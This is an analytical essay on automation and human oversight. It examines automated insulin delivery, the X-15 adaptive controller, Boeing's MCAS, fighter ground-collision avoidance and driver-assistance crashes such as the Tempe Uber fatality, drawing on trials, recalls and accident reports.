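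*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis used a fully automated system for 20 days and conventional treatment for another 20. Their blood glucose was in the target range 53 per cent of the time with the automated system and 38 per cent with conventional treatment, and most participants said the automated system reduced the time they spent managing their diabetes. But they knew which treatment they were using, and 20 days is too short to show whether the time saving would last.

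In the main Control-IQ trial, the algorithm hardly reduced the chore of testing blood with a meter. Participants did this 0.67 times a day with the algorithm and 0.73 times without it. The sensor had presumably already replaced most of these tests.

In hybrid systems, the largest task left to the user is dosing for meals. ADCES advises users to dose for all meals and snacks, ideally 10 to 15 minutes before eating. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026) notes that people often misjudge the carbohydrates in a meal or forget to enter them. Detecting a meal that nobody has entered is one of the hardest problems left for the algorithm. By the time glucose rises, the food is already being absorbed, so insulin delivered in response acts late.

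Some newer systems are designed to work without meal entries. *Fully closed-loop systems* (2026) describes a trial at a residential camp in which 16 adolescents spent three days with each of three methods, which were entering grams of carbohydrate, roughly describing the meal, and entering nothing. Average time in range was between 80 and 83 per cent with all three. The trial was too small to detect modest differences, and three days at a camp differ considerably from a school term. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes a planned trial of a fully automated system that will be more informative, because it will follow 244 adults with type 2 diabetes for 26 weeks.

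*Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* also covers CamAPS HX, the system used in that trial. The system requires no carbohydrate counting or mealtime doses, and automatically calculates how strongly the user responds to insulin. Users can press "Boost" or "Ease Off" to make dosing more or less intense, but the researchers told participants not to use these buttons routinely.

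Automated insulin delivery removes most of the dosing judgement along with the routine work. People with diabetes may simply want to think about something else, and freeing them to do so is arguably a larger benefit than helping them make better decisions about the task, which is the usual argument for letting a system adapt within limits. This benefit doesn't support the claim that automation improves human judgement, because little dosing judgement is left to improve.

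A smaller finding also counts against that claim. Tandem's pump can copy the sensor reading into its dose calculator, so the user doesn't have to type it. According to Innolitics' summary of the US regulatory review, when glucose was above 250 mg/dL, a sustained low followed 13 per cent of doses based on copied readings and 9 per cent of those based on typed ones. There was no significant difference at lower readings. Perhaps typing the number made people think again about the dose, but those who typed it may have been more careful to begin with.

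### New tasks for the user

Dekker and Woods's objection that automating a task changes the work that remains also applies here. Someone using Control-IQ must not inject extra insulin, because the pump would have no record of it and could deliver too much. If they take the pump off for half an hour or more, they should suspend delivery, or the algorithm will keep dosing and counting insulin that never reaches them.

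People often learn to treat mild hypoglycaemia with 15 grams of carbohydrate, but ADCES recommends 5 to 10 grams with an automated system. The algorithm will already have reduced the insulin, so the full 15 grams could raise glucose too much. To respond well, the user has to know what the pump has done in the past half hour.

Some systems also restrict overrides. MiniMed 780G users can't change the suggested mealtime dose while automation is on, and iLet users can't give a manual dose at all. People who want more insulin can still get it by reporting food they haven't eaten. ADCES warns against these "fake carbs" because they raise the risk of hypoglycaemia, and in the iLet they also disrupt the system's adaptation. Designers restrict overrides to protect the algorithm from users' mistakes, but false entries are harder for the system to handle safely than overrides.

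Tandem Diabetes Care lists separate alerts for predicted lows, persistent highs, too much insulin and lost sensor readings, and most repeat every five minutes until the user responds. The alert for highs is better designed than a simple threshold. It sounds if glucose is above 200 and the algorithm does not predict a fall, even though the pump has already increased the insulin. The user then has to check the cartridge, the tubing and the place where insulin enters the skin. The alert partly answers Bainbridge's worry that automatic control hides a failure by compensating for it, by showing the user that the compensation isn't working.

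### Faults and recalls

Software updates can introduce new faults. In February 2025, Tandem phoned customers who had a new version of its software and told them to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), the software could misread the glucose trend if readings dropped out while glucose was above 255, and the pump might then deliver too much or too little insulin. The agency traced the fault to a change in the software's design. The record covers only 85 pumps of one model, and people could still fall back on their programmed rates.

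That fallback does not help when the pump itself stops. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) describes a fault in the Tandem Mobi's vibration motor check. The motor only alerts the user, but if the software wrongly detected a motor failure, the pump stopped delivering insulin. Tandem had reported four serious injuries and no deaths by November 2025.

False blockage alarms in the same model have been linked to many more injuries. When the pump detects a blockage, real or not, it stops insulin delivery until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts it. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a report on the agency's notice. Stopping insulin is the right response to a predicted low, but when the pump stops for a suspected fault, a sleeping user's glucose can rise until the alarm wakes them.

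Other faults were in phone apps. One that Tandem released in February 2024 kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery and could shut the pump down. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7* (2024) lists 224 injuries by mid-April. According to the FDA, some users still had the problem after the first fix, so Tandem released another in August. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Apps Correction* describes a different fault in apps made by Dexcom, which supplies glucose sensors. The apps could fail to show a "Sensor Failed" alert, so users might not realise they were missing both readings and alarms.

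A mechanical fault can also make an adaptive system adjust wrongly. In 2026, Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, announced that tubing in some pods might have a small tear that let insulin leak. The problem affected about 7 million pods, and the company had received 24 reports of serious events. The glucose sensor still worked, so an algorithm would respond to rising glucose by delivering more insulin, some of which would also leak. A system that learns from total daily insulin might then overestimate how much the person needs. The user may notice wet skin or the smell of insulin, but Insulet warned that some leaks could go unnoticed.

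The recalls show that a limit on the commanded dose doesn't limit how much insulin reaches the body. They can't show whether automation does more harm than it prevents, because none of these reports gives an injury rate and people who inject insulin by hand also make mistakes. The trials suggest that most users are better off with automation, at least for glucose control.

### Keeping the skill of manual dosing

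When a vibration motor fault stopped a Tandem Mobi, its user had to switch to a backup method of delivering insulin. Tandem warns that Control-IQ is no substitute for "being ready at any time to take over manual control". Few studies have tested whether users stay ready after years of automation.

There are reasons to expect hybrid users to keep some of the skill. They still count carbohydrate and give mealtime doses, so they practise part of the calculation several times a day. They get much less practice at choosing background rates or dealing with a high reading overnight. The 6 per cent of the time when automation is off adds little practice, because the pump usually just delivers the programmed rate.

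The main Control-IQ trial can't settle this question, because everyone in it had used insulin for at least a year beforehand. They could fall back on dosing by hand, and most were highly educated. A child who starts on an automated system soon after diagnosis may never learn to dose by hand. If the system needs no meal entries, they would not practise counting carbohydrate either. When the pump fails, a parent or clinic may have to work out the child's doses.

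## Automatic flight controls

A pilot may have only seconds to respond when flight controls go wrong, whereas someone whose insulin pump stops usually has time to find a syringe. Aircraft are therefore a harder test of whether people can notice a failure and act on it, and accident inquiries record what happened in unusual detail.

The X-15 rocket plane had a controller that constantly adjusted itself, while the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS and the ground-avoidance system on US fighters follow fixed rules. The X-15's controller and MCAS contributed to fatal crashes, but the ground-avoidance system has saved lives.

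### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

NASA and the US Air Force flew the X-15 from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet (14 km). The pilot then climbed under rocket power, sometimes almost out of the atmosphere, and glided back to land. A small movement of the tail turned the aircraft sharply in dense air but did almost nothing at the top of the climb, so the pilot steered there with small rockets called reaction controls.

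Such an aircraft needs a different gain at different heights. Gain is how strongly a controller responds to an error. Suppose the pilot wants the nose to rise at 5 degrees per second, but it rises at only 3. The error is 2 degrees per second, so a controller with a gain of 0.5 moves the tail by 1 degree to correct it. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly and wobbles. If the gain is too high, each correction overshoots and the aircraft swings back and forth.

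Two of the three X-15s had gains that the pilot selected. The third had the MH-96, a controller that set its own. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate at the verge of instability, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed the rule, which in slightly simplified notation is:

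*y* = |*F*(*δ*)| − *k*

Here *δ* is the controller's output, *F* is a filter that keeps only the frequencies at which instability should appear, and *k* is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when *y* is positive and rises when *y* is negative. The method needs no measurement of the air, because the oscillation indicates how strongly the aircraft is responding to its tail.

Engineers set a maximum and a minimum gain. The controller's motors could also move the tail only part of the way from its resting position. However, a second loop slowly shifted that resting position, which gave the controller the tail's full range. The motors' limit therefore applied only to each quick correction.

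The MH-96 worked well for most of its service. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in dense air and better in thin air. During re-entry, it damped out most of the wobble before the forces on the aircraft built up. An X-15 pilot wrote in an appendix to the report that the system's true superiority was that it "unburdened the pilot", who had time to check instruments and subsystems, and even for "sightseeing". This is direct testimony that automation frees attention, although it comes from only one pilot.

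The MH-96 controller also made some changes in the aircraft harder for pilots to notice. Lowering the landing gear normally tips an aircraft's nose slightly, which confirms to the pilot that the gear has moved. The MH-96 cancelled this tipping, and pilots were uneasy about losing the cue. It also compensated for its own faults. In 65 flights, two lasting failures affected its performance, and a pilot noticed only one of them. Maintenance technicians found eight other failed components that had made no difference in flight. Engineers hope for this reliability in a backup, but it also meant that pilots had little practice at recognising when the controller was failing.

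The gain was often wrong. Electrical noise, turbulence and the pilot's movements could look like instability and drive the gain too low. During re-entry it could stay too high, because slack in the mechanical controls delayed the oscillation that should have brought it down. Pilots usually couldn't feel the difference, but on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch (nose up or down) and roll, and the pitch corrections had used the surfaces' full range of movement.

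### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was making his seventh X-15 flight, and the MH-96's sixty-fifth. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the X-15 |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in an experiment's motor begins to disturb the electrical system, and continues for nearly three minutes |
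| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:32:28 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to direct control of the small rockets |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

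The aircraft had started to drift off its heading during the climb. It was 15 degrees off at its peak of 266,000 feet (81 km), and within another half minute it was descending at right angles to its path. NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams* says the heading instruments in the cockpit worked. But one of Adams's displays had two modes, and Barshi and colleagues think he probably reacted to it as if it were in its usual mode when it was in the other. The control room had no heading display. A controller told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin.

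There was no recommended way to recover an X-15 from a spin, but Adams or the aircraft's natural stability stopped the spin at 118,000 feet. He was then high enough to have a good chance of rolling upright and landing, but the oscillation began seven seconds later.

The gain was at its maximum, which was useful in near-vacuum but far too high for the denser air the aircraft was now entering. It should have dropped, but the oscillation was too large for the gain changer to handle. NASA's engineers had seen a similar fault on earlier flights. Commands big enough to saturate the electronics masked the small, fast signal that the gain changer used to detect instability. The gain then rose when it needed to fall, and the tail surfaces reached their maximum speed and could not keep up, after which the oscillation sustained itself.

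The accident board concluded that Adams had let the aircraft drift because he was distracted, misread his display and possibly had vertigo, and that the MH-96 had then caused the break-up. It recommended a heading display for the control room and vertigo screening for pilots. When Dennehy, Orr and colleagues reviewed the case in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014), it was still the only fatal loss of a crewed aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

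Barshi and Statler, who also worked on that review, put more of the responsibility on the organisation. Managers had not required anyone to test the experiment's motor in flight-like conditions before installing it, and ground control could have ended the mission when the warnings appeared. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres. They also think he had no reliable control during the electrical disturbance and very probably couldn't tell that he lacked it.

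Adams did have an override. Pilots were supposed to disengage the MH-96 when they switched to direct control of the rockets, and he apparently forgot. Barshi and colleagues believe that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. But he had to remember this extra step while handling several malfunctions under an extremely high workload, which made it easier to forget.

Dydek and colleagues argue that a modern adaptive controller would have saved the X-15. They reproduced much of the accident in a simulation by removing 80 per cent of the effectiveness of one tail surface, and their own controller recovered from the same fault. However, they assumed the 80 per cent figure, and their simulated pilot was a program that followed the planned path. It could not misread a display or forget a switch, so the simulation supports a claim about the controller but not about the whole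 flight. Engineers are still pursuing adaptive control. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, the system planned for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft tended to pitch up in some conditions, and the company wanted it to feel the same to pilots as the previous 737. If a sensor showed the nose too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS turned the stabiliser, the large horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS did not learn or adjust this rule itself.

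Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea in October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019. Fortune (2020) reports that in both crashes a single failed sensor triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

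Boeing originally allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the system could also work at low speed, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. A Seattle Times account of the Indonesian investigation, reposted in the forum thread *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, gives both figures. The investigators concluded that the design and certification had not adequately considered how likely a loss of control was.

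Repeated MCAS activations could add up to more than 2.5 degrees of movement. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the faulty sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could activate again after a few seconds. If the pilot undid only part of each movement, the aircraft would end up a little further nose-down every time. The Lion Air captain countered the system many times before the aircraft went into its final dive. As with the X-15's tail, engineers had limited each action but restricted the accumulated effect much less.

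Boeing's safety assessment relied on the pilots to deal with a malfunction and assumed that they would respond within three seconds. According to Malaysiakini, the crew of the accident flight took about eight seconds, as did another crew that had the same problem in the same aircraft the evening before. Boeing had reason to doubt this assumption. CBS News reports that in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and described the condition as "catastrophic".

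The assessment nevertheless classed an unwanted activation as "major", a category less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' finding that the assumptions about how crews would respond, together with the repeated activations, were inconsistent with that classification. A more serious category generally requires more protection against a single failure, so the mistaken assumptions about crews helped to justify weak safeguards on the system.

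The pilots of the Lion Air flight could not have recognised MCAS, because their manuals did not describe it. The House report accused Boeing of "concealing the very existence of MCAS" from pilots, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). The previous evening's crew, helped by a pilot riding as a passenger in the cockpit, had survived by cutting the power to the stabiliser's motor, the remedy for a runaway stabiliser whatever its cause. This shows that a crew could stop MCAS without knowing it existed, but it is poor evidence that an ordinary crew would do so while also handling misleading speed and altitude warnings.

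By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told airlines about the danger and the remedy. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS activated again. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this crew had some of the epistemic access that the Lion Air crew lacked, but by then the approved remedy no longer gave them enough causal power.

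The Indonesian investigators criticised Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots, and a Florida company that had supplied a component, as well as the software. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* examined how the FAA lets some manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees in this role raised important issues inside the company but failed to inform the FAA adequately. The people who could have insisted on a tighter limit therefore lacked the information that would have led them to do so.

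In November 2020, the FAA cleared a redesigned MCAS. It compares two sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can never push the nose down harder than the pilot can counter by pulling on the control column. These changes limit the system's total effect, and safety no longer depends on a pilot making the right diagnosis in three seconds. The FAA also required simulator training.

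### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground in working aircraft. Some pass out in a hard turn as blood drains from the brain, and others become disoriented or concentrate so hard on a target that they don't notice their height. An alarm can't help a pilot who is unconscious, and may come too late even for one who is awake. An aircraft at 500 knots covers about two kilometres in eight seconds, the time the Lion Air crews took to respond.

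The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014 and later on the F-35. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the system rolled it upright and pulled up immediately. It uses the aircraft's position and a stored terrain map to check whether that path would clear the ground ahead, with a margin for error. It takes the controls only when the escape is about to become impossible, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. Once the aircraft is clear, it returns control to the pilot.

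Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose during attack runs. A system that acted earlier could be safer in one sense, but it would interrupt those runs, and pilots would probably switch it off. Its developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the mission second, and preventing collisions third. They used flight tests to find the point by which an alert pilot would already have pulled up, which left the system roughly the last second or two in which an escape was still possible. If it waits that long, almost any activation means the pilot has missed something.

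Pilots know about Auto GCAS and train with it. As an activation approaches, two arrowheads on the head-up display move towards each other. A pilot who disagrees can hold down a switch on the control stick to stop the recovery, or can turn the system off beforehand. A disoriented pilot can also start a similar recovery by pressing a button. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) advise designers to make such technology defer to people. Auto GCAS defers until further delay would kill the pilot, then acts without the pilot's approval. It fits well with Inagaki and Sheridan's suggestion that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do.

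In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn during training in Arizona. His F-16 rolled into a steep dive while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the aircraft and put it into a climb, and the student regained consciousness in time to take over. By 2019, the US Air Force Research Laboratory credited the system with saving seven F-16s and eight pilots.

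Counting saves requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. There is little doubt that the unconscious pilot in the Arizona case would have crashed, but a conscious pilot might have pulled up half a second later without help. The count also leaves out any unnecessary recoveries, and the system cannot prevent every crash. Its terrain map may lack a new radio mast, for example, or the aircraft may be too slow to climb. Even so, it would take a great many unnecessary recoveries to outweigh eight lives, and no pilot flying with either of the other two systems could make a similar calculation.

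### What airline pilots forget

The crews of the X-15 and the MAX had to work out what was wrong before they could act. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested whether airline pilots keep that ability in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Sixteen pilots flew routine and non-routine scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The researchers graded their flying and periodically asked them what they were thinking about.

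The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, although they said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the reasoning that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more when the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

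The study is small and didn't test the same pilots earlier, so it can't show how much ability they had lost. The link with mind-wandering doesn't establish a cause either, since pilots who are weaker at navigation may also be less inclined to think about it. The pattern still makes sense, because steering is a physical habit, which people tend to retain for a long time, while pilots don't practise working out the aircraft's position when a map already shows it.

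Bainbridge expected manual skill to fade without practice, but these pilots had mostly kept theirs. The results fit Margondai and colleagues' interpretation of the aviation evidence. The pilots had more time to think about the flight, but some let their attention drift to unrelated things.

In 2013, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying when conditions are suitable, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published similar advice that year. The FAA's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise flying by hand, both in training and in normal operations when the workload allows. The circular is guidance, so each airline decides how far to follow it.

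Casner's results suggest that hand-flying alone may be the wrong exercise. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but leaves the map on practises steering, the skill that pilots had retained best. To practise the weaker skills, pilots would have to navigate without the map or diagnose an unannounced instrument failure. A simulator is the obvious place to do this. In the engine-monitoring experiment, ten minutes of doing the task by hand improved people's detection of failures, which gives some reason to think that even short sessions could help.

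### Why one system helped

The ability to learn does not distinguish the system that helped from the two that failed. MCAS followed a fixed rule and contributed to two crashes, while the X-15's self-adjusting MH-96 flew 64 times before its fatal flight. Adaptation made the X-15 harder to understand because its pilot could not feel whether the gain was right. But Boeing created a similar problem with MCAS, a much simpler system, by leaving it out of the manual.

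The systems differ more in what they required of a confused or overloaded pilot. Adams had to remember to disengage the MH-96, and the MAX crews had to identify a fault and cut the power before the stabiliser moved too far. If they did nothing, the system continued in the dangerous direction. Both designs depended on quick diagnosis by people under stress, which is close to the ability that Casner found weakest. Auto GCAS is designed for a pilot who may do nothing at all. It recovers the aircraft even if the pilot is unconscious, and the pilot has to act only to stop the recovery.

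The systems also differ in what happens when they are wrong. If Auto GCAS activates unnecessarily, the aircraft usually climbs for a few seconds, which everyone on board would notice. That may spoil an attack, and it could be dangerous near other aircraft. When MCAS acted on a bad reading, it moved the aircraft towards the ground and could do so again. The MH-96 could hold the wrong gain for part of a flight without the pilot noticing, until the air became dense enough for the error to matter.

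Auto GCAS has an easier task than the MH-96 in one respect. A collision with the ground must always be avoided, and a computer with a good map can predict one a few seconds ahead. Its designers could therefore specify exactly when the system should take over from the pilot. The MH-96's engineers had no such moment to choose, because their system had to control the aircraft throughout the flight, in conditions nobody had flown in before.

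## Driver assistance and driverless taxis

Auto GCAS leaves the flying to the pilot and takes over at the last moment. With partial driving automation, the car instead steers, accelerates and brakes for much of the journey, while the driver watches the road and takes over if something goes wrong. If a driverless taxi can't work out how to proceed, it can request help from a remote worker, who doesn't have to watch the journey up to that point.

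SAE International, an engineering standards body, classifies partial automation as Level 2. A Level 4 car does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, and must be able to come to a safe stop without a person's help.

### Taking over at motorway speed

Ford's BlueCruise, Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle in front. Some systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but drivers must still watch the road. Takeover time is how long a driver needs to regain effective control after a warning or hazard appears.

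In a test described in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, a Lexus began its alerts four seconds after the driver looked away. Suppose this happened at 70 mph (113 km/h), or about 31 metres a second, and the driver looked away just as a stationary lorry came into view. The car would travel 125 metres before the alerts began. If the driver took three seconds to respond, it would travel another 94 metres. Firm braking at 7 metres per second squared would take 70 more, so the car would stop about 290 metres from where the driver looked away.

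IIHS's criteria allow up to ten seconds before the first alert, which would raise the total to nearly 480 metres. The three-second response is also optimistic. It comes from a study of Tesla drivers reported in *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech*, and those drivers usually responded to an attention warning by nudging the steering wheel. A nudge shows that a hand is on the wheel, but not that the driver has seen the lorry, understood that it isn't moving and chosen between braking and swerving. Those steps take longer for a driver who is out of the loop, and each extra second adds 31 metres.

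### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel. Uber required operators to watch the road, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

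The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but does not regulate vehicles. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---:|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
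| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
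| 0.02 | | Starts to steer away |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The system had tracked her for more than five seconds, but it discarded the record of her movement each time it changed her classification. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, often a stationary one. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators said they encountered such pedestrians and had trained for them.

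The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber expected the two sets of radar to interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In a Volvo simulation, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

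Uber's system could brake too, but at no more than about three-quarters of the car's maximum deceleration on that road. Uber added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the system slowed the car only gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. These limits reduced the danger of unnecessary braking by relying on the operator to prevent collisions that required earlier or harder braking.

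Vasquez was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap. Her video service account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction just before the crash. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

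The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin reacting in time to prevent the crash. But Uber had made it harder for its operators to stay attentive. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. Until the previous autumn, a second employee had ridden in each car to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, even though checks had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

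### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and the state's oversight of testing. The agency does not assign legal blame. Meyer (2019) reports that an Arizona county attorney cleared Uber of criminal liability in March 2019. According to the law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

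*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes what can happen to people in this position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish posted an early version of the paper in 2016, two years before the Tempe crash. Her main examples were the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447. In both, operators made real mistakes but had to act on confusing information from systems other people had designed.

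She added the Tempe crash to the published version before the NTSB finished its investigation. The full evidence fits her idea only in part, because Vasquez could have acted. Vasquez had working brakes and a clear view of the road, so in Sterz and colleagues' terms she had causal power and could have had epistemic access. She also broke an explicit rule against using a phone.

The idea fits the outcome better. Uber chose to disable the Volvo's braking, delay its own, remove the second employee and rarely check the videos, yet only the person in the driver's seat was convicted of a crime. An operator's guilt doesn't settle how much responsibility the company bears. Elish also accepts that blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, faulty software in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses. The faults were discovered slowly, and by the time the public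 heard about the accidents, investigators had traced the faults to the manufacturer.

### Crash rates and drivers' attention

A test operator watching an experimental system at night is an extreme case. Partial automation might still make driving safer overall, since the systems that millions of ordinary drivers use are finished products.

IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. It compared Nissan and BMW cars with different combinations of safety features. Among 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues, those with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 49 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes per mile travelled than those with neither. Cars that also had the ProPILOT Assist partial automation system had 62 per cent fewer, which looks like an additional benefit.

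But the benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have used ProPILOT Assist. Cicchino therefore doubted that the system was responsible (*Convenience or safety system?*, 2024). Cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. In the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

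The researchers could not tell whether the automation was on when a car crashed, and newer systems may work better. Still, partial automation takes over the continuous work that keeps drivers attentive. Emergency braking, by contrast, leaves that work to the driver and acts only when a collision is close, much as Auto GCAS does in a fighter jet.

Drivers' attention also changes as they get used to the system. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers in one study were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist as at the start. By then, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. A short test drive would not show this change in attention.

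Attention warnings help, but drivers adapt to them too. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab followed 14 people, all new to partial automation, as they drove a Tesla for a month. Over more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot, they triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Most responded quickly enough to prevent a stronger warning. A driver can learn to do that by touching the wheel at the right moment, without paying more attention to the road.

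Another way to keep drivers involved is to let them steer without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would stay hands-off when the driving became unnerving. The survey recorded what people said they would do, and drivers who prefer such cars may already be more cautious. But the result makes sense if people hesitate to make small corrections when they have to reactivate the system afterwards.

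### Updates to cars already on the road

Carmakers can change a car's partial automation while the driver is asleep. A month-long study compared three groups of Volvo drivers whose cars had different versions of Pilot Assist. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, drivers in one group were distracted for more than 30 per cent of the time they used it, throughout the month. The groups used the system differently, but the researchers could not say whether the software was the reason.

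Carmakers can also use remote updates to address safety problems. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them software with more warnings for inattentive Autopilot users. Four months later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into the remedy because updated cars had continued to crash. It noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the update and could reverse it. The recall required no garage visits, but updating a car's software does not ensure that its driver behaves differently.

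NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using the company's self-driving software had run red lights or driven in the wrong direction. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect. Tesla requires drivers to supervise this software too, but they might have only a moment to correct the car when it behaves this way.

In March 2026, NTSB (2026) announced its findings on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which happened in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024. In each crash, a Mustang Mach-E travelling hands-free at highway speed hit a stationary vehicle. The agency concluded that the drivers' overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes, and called for standard performance requirements and greater oversight. Its conclusion about overreliance is similar to that of its Tempe report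 six years earlier, although the Ford drivers were customers using a finished product.

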